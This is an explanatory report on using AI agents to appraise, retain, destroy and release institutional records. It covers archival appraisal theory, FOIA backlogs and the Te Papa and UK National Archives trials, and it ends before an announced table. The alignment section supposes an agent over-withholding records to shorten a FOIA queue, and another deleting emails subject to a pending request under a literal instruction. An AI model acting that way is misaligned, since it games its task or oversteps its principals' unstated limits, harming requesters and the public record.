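# Aligning AI agents that select institutional records and decide who may see them

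## Records, archives and the decisions being given to AI agents

A record is information that an institution makes or receives in the course of its business and keeps as evidence of that business. Archives preserve the records that have lasting value and open them to readers. Officials and archivists decide whether to keep a record, what to withhold from it, when to open it and how people will find it. In the 2020s government bodies began to hand parts of this work to software. Some now plan to give it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and can act on other systems, for example by moving, releasing or deleting files.

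Any email or spreadsheet is a document, and the figures in it are data. Whether it is also a record depends on what the institution does with it. Under US law, material is a federal record if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and preserves it, or should, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information it contains. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) gives examples in a memo to agencies, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham (2026) reported on in late August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. In one, an employee asks an AI platform questions while exploring topics for a paper, changes topic and never uses the answers. Those answers are probably not records, and the agency needs no permission to delete them.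 In another, an agency logs what its staff do on an AI platform, and its security department captures one employee's log for an investigation. That log becomes a federal record, but its text is unchanged, so a program that reads only the text could not detect the change in status.

### The life of one email

Suppose an official in a British transport ministry emails a contractor in 2026 to approve a cheaper bridge repair than the inspector recommended. The email quotes the contractor's prices and mentions that the inspector is on sick leave. It is a born-digital record, meaning that it was created electronically, unlike a scanned letter. Its provenance is who created it, in what function, and how it came to be where it is. Cloud email systems provide little of this information by themselves, so British government guidance, *AI Insights* (2025), advises departments to note the holder's role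 and the creation date for every new account.

A retention schedule is an approved rule saying how long an institution keeps each class of records and what then happens to them. Disposal means carrying out the schedule's final instruction, which is either to destroy the records or to transfer them to an archive. Nobody has time to apply a schedule message by message, so the ministry sets a default for the whole account based on the importance of the official's work, and it may try to weed out trivial and personal mail early. In the United States, an agency may destroy records only under a schedule that NARA has approved. Some of these schedules let an agency delete a record as soon as it is no longer needed, provided that the agency needs it for less than 180 days and for no legal or financial purpose.

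Old accounts often have no schedule. For these, *AI Insights* recommends a first review, preferably five to ten years after creation, to remove what the department no longer needs. A second review can then decide what has historical value. Choosing which records have enough lasting value for an archive to keep permanently is called appraisal, and archivists have rival theories about what gives records that value. If the bridge email is discarded at either review, or if the official had settled the matter by telephone, later readers will face an archival silence, which is the absence of people or events from the record because nobody documented them or because the documents were not kept or cannot be found.

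If the email passes, the ministry must transfer it to The National Archives, or to another approved archive, within 20 years of its creation. US agencies transfer permanent records after 15 to 30 years. Before release, a reviewer checks the email for information that the institution should still withhold, a step called sensitivity review. The institution can withhold information only under an exemption that the law recognises, such as personal privacy. The reviewer might redact the email by masking the line about sick leave in the released copy and leaving the original intact. Or the archive might put the whole email under an embargo, also called a closure period, which keeps it closed for a fixed time or until a named event.

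People can request records before they reach an archive. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request federal records, and the UK has an act of the same name, so a journalist could ask for the bridge email the week after the official sends it. Once the email is open to the public, a reader still has to find it, which depends on how the catalogue describes it, how good the search engine is and whether the reader can use either one.

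The official's email has therefore passed through several separate decisions, and only some mistakes in them can be undone. An archive can open a record that it closed for too long or correct a bad catalogue entry, but it cannot recover a destroyed email or make readers forget a medical detail that it released.

### When software proposes, decides or acts

Software can propose, make or carry out any of these decisions. It proposes when it marks an email as worthless and leaves the rest to an archivist. It decides when its mark takes effect unless somebody objects. If someone has given it permission, it can also carry out the decision by deleting the email from the server or publishing it on the website. An archivist can catch a mistaken proposal by spending some time reading. Once software acts on its own marks, an archivist can't correct a mistake unless someone has built in a delay or a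 backup.

When a tool makes recommendations about a very large number of records, recommending becomes hard to distinguish from deciding. The UK Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, describes one such case in *Automated Digital Document Review*. Its tool scores old files by words and phrases that tend to mark valuable or worthless documents. The tool has reviewed 5.1 million files, and on 22 July 2022 the Cabinet Office permanently destroyed 1,663,180 of them. Under its procedure, an archivist studies the tool's report, tests samples, obtains permission from the departmental record officer and runs the deletion command. The Cabinet Office therefore calls deletion a human decision. That is a fair description of how the batch was approved, but the score usually determined whether a particular file was destroyed. The Cabinet Office estimates that one person can review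 at most 200,000 documents a year, so one reviewer would have needed more than eight years to read everything it destroyed that day.

The Cabinet Office's tool follows fixed rules and produces a report. An AI agent could go on to choose the next folder, request permission and run the deletion. This raises the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system do what those entitled to direct it intend, including respecting limits they did not state. Records work has many such limits. For example, a records manager might tell an agent to delete every email past its retention period when a FOIA request for some of those emails arrived the week before. *Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance* (2025), from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the FOIA ombudsman within NARA, explains that an agency that still holds such a record must process it for the requester and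 keep it until any appeal or lawsuit is over. The manager surely meant to exempt those emails but did not say so. Similarly, an agent told to shorten a queue of requests might over-withhold, meaning withhold information that no valid ground protects, if masking a doubtful passage is quicker than weighing it.

Recall and precision describe how often a system errs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails contain something sensitive, and a program flags 80 emails, 40 of them correctly. Recall is the share of the items a system should flag that it does flag, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly, here 40 of 80, or 50%. If nobody checked further, ten sensitive emails would be released and 40 harmless ones withheld. Accuracy alone would not reveal these errors. The program classifies 950 of the 1,000 emails correctly, or 95%, and a program that flagged nothing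 would get the same score.

Which error matters more depends on the decision. For a program that looks for worthless files, *AI Insights* suggests a benchmark of under 1% for false positives (valuable files marked as worthless) and perhaps 5% for false negatives (worthless files missed), because keeping a worthless file is less risky than destroying a valuable one. In sensitivity review, a false negative releases sensitive information, so reviewers have reason to prioritise recall. This leads to more false positives, and each one that nobody corrects withholds a record unnecessarily.

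### Why institutions turn to AI

Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021) observed in *Archives and AI* that archivists selected and reviewed records largely by hand for as long as the size of the collections allowed it. Email collections are too large for this. Baron and Wilczek (2026) report in *FOIA's Future* that NARA holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them. They mainly blame the protocol that has archivists screen the messages by hand for personal and other exempt information. Software could speed up the screening, but it would not change NARA's policy of restricting records with personal information for 75 years. Under that policy, the last emails of the George W. Bush administration open by default only in 2084.

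Staff also can't keep up with requests from the public. A FOIA request counts as backlogged once it has waited longer than the legal limit of 20 working days, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Baron and Wilczek put the backlog at 71,790 requests in fiscal 2012 and 222,328 in fiscal 2024. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2024, 267,056, which is the better one to use because the department compiles it from the agencies' own annual reports. The backlog grew another 27% over the next year.

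| US government, fiscal year | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA requests received | 713,168 | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Requests processed | 769,903 | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 |
| Backlog at year's end | 102,828 | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Full-time FOIA staff | 4,122 | 5,628 | 4,823 |

On these figures, agencies closed about 187 requests per full-time worker in 2015 and 339 in 2025, but still fell behind. Request volume is only part of the reason. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that many experienced FOIA staff left the government in fiscal 2025, so AI is meant partly to make up for a shortage of staff.

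No single kind of software would clear the queue. Agencies closed almost half of the requests they processed in 2025 without making any decision on exemptions, and the most common reason was that they found no records. Faster redaction would not help with those cases, though better search might. Agencies also add to their work by keeping records too long. Of those that answered OGIS's survey question, 46.6% had found requested records that they should already have destroyed under their schedules.

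### Adoption in late 2026

Archivists who plan for AI mostly imagine a chain of tools. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a scoping study from the GLOW project at Loughborough University, draws on workshops and 27 interviews in the UK and the US, according to an announcement circulated by the Coalition for Networked Information. Interviewees repeatedly said that there are now more born-digital records than people can process. John Sheridan of The National Archives described the likely answer as "a series of sieves". Simple tools first recognise file types or pick out names, then machine learning and language models bring the more valuable material to experts to judge. This plan is reassuring as long as each sieve only sorts, but if an early one also discards records, the more capable tools and the experts will never see them.

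Most of the tools US agencies use today belong to the early sieves. In OGIS's survey, which ran from January to March 2025, 50 of 269 agencies (18.6%) reported using AI in FOIA work, but the question asked only about using AI or machine learning to index, catalogue or organise records to help find the ones requested. Baron and Wilczek add that these tools are mostly litigation products that search for keywords, remove duplicates and mask number patterns such as social security numbers. Agencies have bought more tools since. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, cites a Washington Post investigation as reporting that the Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft, the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone, and Customs and Border Protection is acquiring one from Google.

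The State Department has gone further by using AI to judge the content of records. In Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records*, Timothy Kootz, a senior State Department official, says the department already uses AI to review diplomatic cables for declassification, "faster and more consistently than a human team". He was speaking on a panel sponsored by a software vendor, where he gave no error rates.

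NARA is more cautious. Its published inventory of AI uses includes three tools in production that tag about 2 million digital records for museum visitors, search the staff intranet, and find government records on Amelia Earhart's last flight, respectively. None of these decides what to withhold. NARA is still piloting software to detect and redact personal information in digitised records, and is comparing a custom model on Amazon's platform with Google's ready-made service. It also plans a tool to find and redact records for FOIA requests, but gives no date. The health department is piloting redaction software whose suggestions human analysts approve, according to its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*.

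Software's role in destroying records has been most visible in the UK, where the Cabinet Office's deletion tool is in regular use. FCDO Services, a government services body, also runs a sensitivity review service that marks passages in records selected for permanent preservation and notes which exemption of the UK act may apply. Other work is at an earlier stage. The Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) describes Project Kestrel, which produced a prototype that groups emails by content so that a reviewer can judge each group together. Because real mailboxes hold private and legally protected material, the team tested the prototype on emails generated by a language model, so its performance on a real official's inbox is unknown. The National Archives is investigating AI for appraisal, selection and sensitivity review, according to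 a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Archives*.

Australian agencies use AI widely but seldom for records. The National Archives of Australia's *Check-up 2025 whole of government summary report* (2026) presents a survey of 175 agencies from late 2025. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* highlights that 87% of the agencies used AI, but 15% used it to manage information and 8% to create metadata, the descriptions people use to find records. The agencies' digital holdings had more than doubled in a year, to just over a million terabytes. At the time of iTnews' *National Archives identifies four "areas of interest" for AI*, the archive itself used AI only for tasks such as summarising text. It hoped to finish trials of AI for transcription, description, search and "access examination", which means checking records against the exemptions in Australian archives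 law, by the end of 2026. The archive chose publicly accessible records as the sample, which protects privacy but makes the trials a weak test of access examination, because these records contain little that an examiner should flag.

Full agents are still mostly plans. J.D. Smith, who helps run administrative services for the US Defense Department, told the same panel as Kootz that his team wants to deploy AI "personas" tied to the department's retention schedules. The personas would identify, classify and file records, add missing metadata and carry out preservation freezes (orders that suspend destruction). People would move into oversight. Baron and Wilczek look further ahead, to agents that handle a FOIA request from start to finish. The rules lag behind both ideas. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing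 FOIA's Frontier* that a subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee called in 2024 for Justice Department guidance on AI in FOIA work. The department had issued none by the end of September 2026.

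## What makes a record worth keeping

Archivists disagree about where the value of a record comes from, and an agent that selects records will apply one of their theories even if nobody has chosen it. A small case shows how far the theories diverge. Suppose that in 2026 a junior caseworker in a benefits office emails a supervisor to ask whether a missing medical form is reason enough to refuse a disability claim. The supervisor replies that the team is behind on its targets, so the caseworker should refuse every claim that lacks the form and let people appeal. The refusal letter in the official case file gives insufficient evidence as the only reason. The email thread stays in the caseworker's mailbox, and ten years later somebody has to decide whether to keep it.

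### Whether archivists should choose at all

Hilary Jenkinson, the English archivist who wrote *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, thought that archivists should not select records. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (Hohmann, 2016) sets out his reasoning. People in an office write records to get routine business done, not to address posterity. Jenkinson called this quality impartiality. The records may still contain lies, but nobody wrote them to persuade a historian. An archivist who picks out the records that historians will want is shaping the collection for posterity, so the collection loses that impartiality. Selection also breaks the links between records. An office spreads one decision over many documents, and each makes full sense only beside the others. In the benefits case, for example, the letter looks like an ordinary refusal without the emails.

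Jenkinson knew how many records there were. Estimates at the time put the records of the First World War at the same bulk as everything else in the Public Record Office (Tschan, 2002, *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*). He thought the office that made the records should do any destroying, before the archive received them and only for its own business reasons. Under this rule, an archive's agent can simply accept what the office sends, remove exact copies and judge nothing. The office's agent has the harder job of destroying whatever the office no longer needs, without considering the interests of historians. For a thread about a claim, it would have to know how long the claimant can appeal and how long auditors can ask questions, and delete the thread once both periods have ended.

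The Canadian archivist Terry Cook (1999) objects that this makes the administrator the sole agent of destruction, who may destroy too much or may choose what to keep based on how history will judge the office. The supervisor has a reason to want the thread gone, and an agent that takes its instructions from the supervisor's office could delete it as routine housekeeping. Jenkinson saw part of the problem and wanted archivists to make sure that administrators did not "destroy unreasonably". But an archivist can't recognise unreasonable destruction without some idea of what is worth keeping. Leaving survival to chance doesn't make an archive better evidence either. German bombs later destroyed 60% of the First World War records whose bulk had prompted the *Manual*, and historians gained nothing from the fact that no archivist had chosen which records were lost.

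Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives held that archivists have to choose which records to keep. *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) distinguishes between primary value (a record's usefulness to the office that made it) and secondary value (its usefulness to anyone else afterwards). A record has evidential value if it shows how an agency was organised and what it did, and informational value if it contains information about the people, places or events the agency dealt with. Many records have both kinds of secondary value.

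To judge evidential value, an archivist asks which offices made the important decisions and which files show how the agency performed each of its functions. Schellenberg's general rule is that the lower an office is in the hierarchy, the less valuable its records are. He would keep almost all the files of agency heads, but for routine work he would keep summaries and a few sample cases. Staff at the Office of Price Administration, which ran US price controls and rationing in the Second World War, used this approach to cut the records of its main programmes to less than 1% of the total. For informational value, Schellenberg proposes three tests. The first is uniqueness, or whether other sources contain the same information in as full and usable a form. The second is form, which covers how concentrated the information is and whether people can read and use it. The third is importance, which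 he calls "the realm of the imponderable". In his view, individual records about private people usually have little research value, because scholars use them in the aggregate and published statistics often already provide the aggregate information.

An agent following Schellenberg would probably destroy the thread, since its author is junior, the claimant is unknown and the office's statistics already include the refusal. But Schellenberg makes an exception for actions that depart significantly from the norm and do not appear in policy-level records, and the supervisor's reply may be one of them. To apply the exception, the agent would have to know what the official policy was and whether anyone higher up had recorded the practice, so it would need access to much more than one mailbox. Schellenberg himself insists that archivists appraise an agency's documentation as a whole. He also quotes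 a colleague, G. Philip Bauer, who thought that notable departures from policy either get reported upwards or never enter the junior office's records. The benefits thread is a counterexample, because staff in the junior office wrote the practice down and had good reason not to report it.

The German archivist Hans Booms argues in *Überlieferungsbildung*, a lecture from 1991, that nobody can assume in advance that a president's office produces more significant records than a social security office far below it. Rank shows who had authority over a matter but doesn't measure how much the matter affected people.

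### Looking for value outside the record

Booms (1972) argues in *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* that records have no value in themselves. Archivists judge them by a standard they mostly absorb from their own society without noticing. German archivists had tried to avoid this by keeping whatever future historians would need, but Booms objected that this would require clairvoyance. He proposed using the values of the people who were alive when the records were new. A team of archivists would study the published opinion of a period of at most twenty years, identify the events and conflicts people then thought important, and use hindsight to discard what had come to nothing. They would write this up as a documentation plan, submit it to outside critics, and rank the records by it.

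Under this theory, the decision to keep the thread depends on whether refused benefits were a public controversy in 2026. The agent would need the newspapers, parliamentary debates and campaigners' reports of that year, and would have to set aside what people think in 2036. A language model can read far more of this material than a team of archivists can, so AI might make Booms's plan practical, even though he later suspected it had been too complicated to use. But benefit claimants can seldom get published, so published opinion would mostly leave out their views.

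East Germany is an extreme case. Its archivists had argued against Booms in print for years, but by 1984 they had quietly completed a plan like his under another name. Because East German newspapers printed little beyond what the ruling party ordered, the archivists filled the plan with party resolutions. Booms reports that it called for records proving that the country had reached the highest stage of socialism in the late 1980s, when its economy was close to ruin. The archivists told him that they had never used the plan to appraise a file.

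By 1991 Booms had reduced the plan to a chronicle of events that would refresh archivists' memories, and he relied much more on provenance. Staff at the German Federal Archives identified the agency with primary responsibility for a task, kept its files and destroyed most of the overlapping files from other agencies, which removed about 60% of the ministries' documents. He sampled long runs of case files, for example by taking those for every surname beginning with "La" at five-year intervals. If the benefits office used that method, the thread would survive only if the claimant had the right surname and someone had moved the emails into the case file.

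Cook developed a related approach called macro-appraisal, which the National Archives of Canada adopted in 1991. The archivist first asks which government functions matter most to society and where officials have discretion over people's lives, then identifies the offices that carry out those functions, and only then looks at documents. Deciding disability claims would rank high, so an agent would look for records of how staff really decided them, and would keep this thread or a sample of similar ones. It would have to know where practice departs from the official procedure, which organisation charts don't show. The main weakness is that archivists rank functions before they see the records, so files from a low-ranked function are discarded unopened. An agent could apply one mistaken ranking to millions of emails in an afternoon. In 1972, Booms had made a similar complaint about an older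 German method that ranked agencies by function. He added that the activities of government offices are only part of political life.

Archivists can instead start from a subject and ignore institutional boundaries. Samuels (1986), in *Who Controls the Past*, proposed "documentation strategies" because archivists had no technique for choosing the small portion of modern records they could keep. In these strategies, archivists, historians and record creators together pick a continuing issue, activity or region and plan how to document it. If they picked disability benefits, they would want the thread, and they might also collect papers from claimants' organisations or interview people whose claims the office had refused. An agent could help by comparing what different archives hold, but it would also have to identify what nobody has documented, which it can't do from the mailbox.

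Abraham (1991), in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, reviewed twenty years of literature and suspected that the difference between documentation strategies and an ordinary collecting policy was "more apparent than real". Booms made the more fundamental objection that documents archivists gather around one event answer the questions for which they were gathered, and may be of little use to a researcher with another question. In over twenty years of working with historical advisory boards, he also found that academics gave the highest ratings to the records most useful for their own research. A group like the one Samuels describes could have the same problem.

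### Changing the verdict later

None of these archivists could be sure of having chosen well, and Leonard Rapport, an American archivist, concluded that archives should keep checking their choices. In *No Grandfather Clause* (1981), Rapport observes that every public archive holds records it would refuse if an agency offered them today, and asks why they should keep taking up shelf space. The Society of American Archivists credits Rapport with changing the concept of permanently valuable records to one of records worthy of continued preservation. Ledwell, in *The theory of reappraisal and deaccessioning of archival material*, cites a 1987 Canadian survey of 100 archival institutions in which 65% said they regularly reappraised and removed collections, though only 15% of those had a formal requirement to do so.

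An agent could easily follow Rapport's instruction every year, asking whether the archive would accept each holding now and proposing to remove any it would not. It would have to know the current standards and the reasons for the original decision. *Invitation to a Bonfire*, a reply to Rapport, accepts such broad reviews only when an archive's general standards were wrong, and not merely because an archivist may have misjudged a particular case. This objection is stronger when software makes reviews easy to repeat, because a record that fails even one review is lost. If each review removed 5% of what was left, ten reviews would remove 40% of the collection, even if no single review looked drastic. The benefits thread might survive a review in 2036 but be removed in 2056, in a decade when nobody was writing about disability.

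The South African archivist Verne Harris doubted that any method could make an archive reflect the past. Even a complete set of records would show only a sliver of what happened, because people write down so little of it. Offices then lose or destroy most of what they wrote, and archivists select from the remainder, so readers get a sliver of a sliver. In the benefits case, even a perfect archive would hold the officials' account of the claimant and nothing in the claimant's own words. Archivists still have to choose, and Harris's point does not settle which records they should take. But it implies that an agent should keep an account of what it rejected and why, and never present what survives as the whole. The agent would also need sources from outside the office to learn whose experience the office never wrote down.

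### Whether a schedule settles the question

One could argue that an institution can skip this theory and delegate appraisal to an agent, because retention schedules state which records are valuable and an agent can apply them.

The first premise holds only where someone has already appraised the records. NARA marks records as permanent on a schedule once it has determined that they have archival value, so the schedule is a list of earlier decisions. Such a list can be good, because, as Schellenberg thought, archivists could precisely identify which types of record in a particular agency met the standards for value, even though the standards themselves could never be precise. A schedule fails when a record belongs to no listed type, as with the many old email accounts that have no schedule, or when the decision is out of date.

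As for the second premise, suppose that AI applies written rules accurately, which trials would have to test. Schedules deal with classes of records, so the agent must first decide which class the thread belongs to. The schedule might tell the office to destroy routine correspondence about claims after two years and to keep policy records permanently. The thread is correspondence about one claim, but the supervisor's reply also set a policy for the team. Schellenberg wrote, long before email, that staff cannot always recognise a policy document when they create it, because policies usually arise from particular transactions. Whoever classifies the thread therefore decides its value, and the schedule has no rule for classifying it.

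Even if both premises were true, they would show only that an agent can carry out appraisal decisions, not that it can make them. In *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection*, Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two by treating selection as the step that implements an appraisal, and they suggest that AI may have more potential in selection than in appraisal. They also think that human intervention will remain critical and that no general framework for using AI in appraisal is possible. Their article reports on a webinar with 81 participants, held before today's language models existed, so it is evidence of what specialists believed in 2022 rather than of what AI can do now.

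The argument fails, but it is still unclear whether an agent could appraise well. Schellenberg wrote that no technique could reduce decisions about value to "a mechanical operation", but a model that reads a whole series of files and gives reasons for its choice is hardly mechanical in the way a sorting machine is. His three tests, uniqueness, form and importance, suggest how to divide the work. Uniqueness and form depend on facts that an agent can check. It could compare the thread with the office's manuals, appeal files and statistics much faster than a person could, and report that nothing else mentions the supervisor's instruction. Importance depends on who wants the record and why, so there is no set of correct answers for training or testing an agent. An institution that delegates judgments of importance has to choose a theory of value first, and then defend it to people who hold a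 different one.

### Why stand-ins for value fail

Developers can avoid that choice by having the agent predict something measurable that tends to accompany value. The author's rank is one candidate, but relying on it is risky even when it does predict value. Suppose senior officials sent 1,000 emails, of which 100 are worth keeping, and junior staff sent 50,000, of which 500 are. A senior email is then ten times as likely to be worth keeping as a junior one. Yet an agent that kept only the senior emails would save 100 of the 600 worth keeping, a recall of 17%, and would lose the benefits thread. It would also keep 900 emails of no lasting value.

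Past use is also a flawed measure of a record's value. Low use may reflect poor access, since readers can't request a record that is closed or badly described in the catalogue. Powell, in *Archival Reappraisal*, notes that many American archivists feared that applying Rapport's criteria would mean destroying records simply because few researchers had consulted them. Use changes with academic fashion, too. Not long after Schellenberg advised archivists to look near the top of the hierarchy, many historians turned from great men and events to the lives of ordinary people. Some records matter a great deal to people who are not researchers. Schellenberg said that the US land-entry papers, which record how settlers acquired public land, barely met his test of importance, and that scholars seldom used them to study how the West was settled. But no official would have dared to recommend destroying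 them, because private titles to land depended on them.

A third stand-in, similarity to what archivists kept before, is the natural choice for machine learning because past decisions supply the training data. Colavizza and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers learned to replicate experts' decisions about which messages in two email collections had business value. Business value is what Schellenberg called primary value, so even a classifier that matched every decision would not show whether anyone outside the office needs the emails. Training on the records archivists chose to keep permanently would come closer to showing this, but it would also preserve the values those archivists held, and values can change quickly. An archivist from Dresden told a conference in 1991 that in the year and a half since communism fell, many records that had seemed important to her no longer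 did, and vice versa.

Combining the three measures helps less than it appears to. The thread would score low on all of them because its author is junior, nobody has requested it, and it bears little resemblance to anything in the archive. But if earlier archivists preferred files by senior staff, those are the files that readers could request and that a model would learn to imitate, so all three low scores could come from that one preference.

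Even an agent that judges records well could cause losses if many archives relied on it. Schellenberg wrote that complete consistency in judging informational value is "as undesirable as it is impossible", because when archivists disagree, one archive may preserve what another discards. Officials now claim consistency as one of the advantages of AI review. But if hundreds of archives used the same model with the same instructions, they would all reject the same kinds of record, and no archive would hold what the others had discarded. One partial safeguard is to keep a sample of records chosen without using the agent's scores. Booms's selection by surname nearly does this, although random selection would be better because surnames vary with language and ancestry. Archivists could then examine the sample to estimate what the agent was discarding.

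### Keeping everything and letting AI search it

The other way to avoid choosing is to keep everything. Even Rapport, who wanted archives to clear their shelves, wrote that if storage, preservation and service cost nothing he would save a copy of every document, "however trivial", since that would provide for every conceivable future use. Colavizza and colleagues cite the view that traditional appraisal has become obsolete now that archives hold data for computers to analyze. Keeping everything would also meet Jenkinson's two concerns, because nobody would have shaped the collection for posterity and the benefits emails would remain beside the letter they explain.

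Schellenberg gave two main reasons against keeping everything in 1956: no government could afford the space and staff, and scholars could not find their way through the mass. Both reasons are weaker now, because text takes up little disk space and AI search can find a relevant thread among millions of uncatalogued messages. Search also involves selection, since an agent that shows a historian twenty emails leaves out all the others. But the historian can search again next year with a better tool, while nobody can reappraise records that the office has destroyed. This is a strong argument for waiting to destroy records if one is unsure which theory of value is right.

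Storage is only part of the cost. Digital files need upkeep so that people can open them after the original software is gone. Schellenberg already complained that punch cards and tapes were commonly unusable without expensive equipment. Review before release costs far more. NARA has kept 634 million White House emails and opened less than 1% of them to the public. At the Cabinet Office's estimate of 200,000 documents per reviewer per year, one reviewer would need 3,170 years to read them all once. A government that keeps everything will therefore need AI to decide what readers may see as well as to search, or its huge archive will stay closed. The government will also have more records to search for every FOIA request.

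The people whom the records describe may be harmed the most. Schellenberg listed the files that a government might hold on one soldier: military service, medical history, pension, property taxes and welfare. When he wrote, these were paper files in separate series, and combining them took effort. An agent with access to all of them could assemble a life history in minutes. This ability makes a complete archive usable, but it also makes the archive more dangerous to the claimant in the benefits case, who gave medical details to get a payment and never agreed to have them stored for decades. Closing the records reduces this danger as long as they stay closed and nobody breaks in.

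Keeping everything might also change what officials write. Schellenberg repeated a description of the telephone as the "great robber of history", because important matters settled by phone leave no document. A supervisor who expected every email to be permanent and searchable would probably have called the caseworker instead. The archive would then have kept every document, but the only one about the decision would be the letter citing insufficient evidence. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and some officials will always be careless, but it limits what even free storage could achieve.

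The position is therefore most convincing for records that contain little about private individuals, such as technical reports or the working papers behind a published policy. An archive can postpone appraising these with little downside and let later archivists judge them with better tools. The position is weakest for large runs of case files. The benefits thread falls between the two, because the supervisor's instruction is worth preserving but the claimant's medical details can do harm. An archive could keep the thread and mask the claimant's details, but someone would still have to notice the instruction.

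## How well AI applies retention rules to real records

A retention schedule may require an office to keep expense claims for seven years and then destroy them. A program applies this rule when it marks a claim from 2015 as due for destruction. If the claim is in the file of a fraud inquiry, the program has to interpret the rule, because the claim is now also evidence and the schedule may have a separate class for that. If the same file contains a clerk's note that a minister ordered the inquiry closed, and no class covers such a note, the program has to judge the note's value as a record.

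Applying a retention rule usually requires only the record and the schedule, and two trained people would normally reach the same answer. Interpreting a rule often requires facts from outside the record. For example, NARA's memo on AI materials lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record once they have created the record that follows from it, so an AI-written draft might be disposable once the final report exists. But whether the draft counts as a record depends on how staff used it. Judging a record's value has no agreed answer because archivists hold rival theories of value. A trial can therefore measure only how often software agrees with particular judges.

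### The Te Papa experiment

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, tested how well a language model could apply a retention schedule that is legally in force. Watkins and Twist, the museum's collections data manager and its archivist, describe the test in *Can AI appraise Te Papa’s public records?*. The museum had 32,000 records to sort, including memoranda, photographs, sketches and exhibition files from 1865 onwards. Most are on paper, so the model used the museum's catalogue entries instead of the records themselves. Each record had to be assigned to a class in the museum's own schedule, approved in March 2025, or in the general schedules that the national archive issues. The class determines whether the museum keeps the record, destroys it or transfers it to the national archive.

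They first tried to do this without AI. Watkins wrote a script that looked for words shared by the catalogue entries and the schedules, but there were too few. The schedules use formal legal language, while many staff members had written the entries over the years, each in their own vocabulary. Some matches were also misleading. For example, a "donation" could be a gift of money or an object given to the collection.

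The team then loaded the schedules into OpenAI's Assistants platform and submitted the entries one at a time. They instructed the model to act as a strict appraiser and return the most suitable class, its confidence and its reasons. At first, the model confidently returned classes that did not exist and merged the definitions of others. Watkins and Twist blamed the format of the schedules, a nested file with narrower classes inside broader ones. When they replaced it with a flat table, the model became much better at distinguishing the definitions.

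Four adjustments improved the results further:

- The team wrote clearer instructions about how the model should respond.
- Their script scanned each entry for keywords and put a hint in front of it.
- They limited what the model could see, so that generic information would not drown out the details of the individual record.
- The script checked that the returned class existed, and asked the model to try again if it did not.

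With these changes, the model succeeded about 75% of the time. Watkins and Twist do not explain how they judged whether an answer was right, or whether more than one person did the judging. The automatic check could not have confirmed that an answer was right, because it caught only impossible answers and would have passed a real class that was wrong for the record.

In one test, the model appraised 1,000 records in 3.5 hours for about NZ$12. At the same rates, appraising the whole collection would take 112 hours, cost NZ$384 and put about 8,000 records in the wrong class. Nobody would know which 8,000 were wrong, which limits the benefit of the low price. At two minutes per answer, a person would need 1,067 hours to check them all. Staff could reduce that work by concentrating on the doubtful answers if the model's confidence scores were reliable, meaning that about 80% of the answers given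 with 80% confidence were correct. However, Watkins and Twist report no test of the scores.

The museum decided not to go ahead because Watkins and Twist concluded that the model did not understand the context of choosing between record classes, and that they could not safely delegate that choice to it. The error rate was not the reason. In their example, similar records could fit either a class for research, which the museum keeps, or a class for agency history and social development, which goes to the national archive. The choice affects where curators and outside researchers can use the records, and it affects the museum's relations with other institutions.

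This was a good reason to stop, but it doesn't show that a language model cannot weigh such consequences. The team had asked the model only to match descriptions to definitions. They had also removed provenance notes and associated people and places, after a Māori curator advised them on cultural and privacy concerns. A person who saw only the remaining fields might have struggled too, and the museum reports no human results for comparison. If two classes fit a record equally well, the difficulty lies partly in the schedule, and anyone choosing between them has to interpret it. The 75% therefore combines records where the rules are easy to apply with records where they are hard to interpret. A newer model would probably score higher, but the museum would still need a separate figure for each kind of record to know what it could delegate.

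### What a wrong class costs

A success rate counts every error equally, although some errors matter far more than others. Let N(i,j) be the number of records that belong in class i but that the software puts in class j, and let c(i,j) be a weight for how much one such mistake matters. The weighted error total is the sum of N(i,j) × c(i,j) over every pair of different classes. A simple count of errors sets every weight to 1.

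Putting a record in the wrong class does almost no harm when both classes lead to the same outcome, though the stated reason for keeping the record will be wrong. Confusing a class the museum keeps with one it transfers to another institution does more harm, but the two institutions can usually fix the mistake by moving the record. If the software puts a permanent record in a class due for destruction and someone destroys it, the record is lost permanently. The opposite mistake wastes storage and may result in personal information being kept longer than the law allows.

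Suppose that 200 of Te Papa's 8,000 hypothetical errors put a permanent record in a class due for destruction. If another model made only 4,000 errors, but 1,000 of them were of that kind, it would be right 87.5% of the time rather than 75%, yet the museum would lose five times as many permanent records if it acted on the answers. An institution choosing between the two would need to know which classes each one confuses.

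### What the UK classifiers learned

The UK National Archives ran into a similar problem with accuracy scores around 2020, when it tested machine learning for selecting digital records. *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, by Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues, compares products from five suppliers with a tool the archive built itself. The main data was a set of 118,677 files from the archive's own records system, which fell under 20 retention schedules, four of them for permanent preservation. The folders were better organised than most government shared drives and would have given away the answers, so the archive asked suppliers to use only the content of the files.

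The archive's own team tested several simple methods on 18,767 files held out of the training data. These included naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence, and logistic regression, which can account for words that tend to occur together. The table compares them with a program that keeps nothing, using counts calculated from the published rates.

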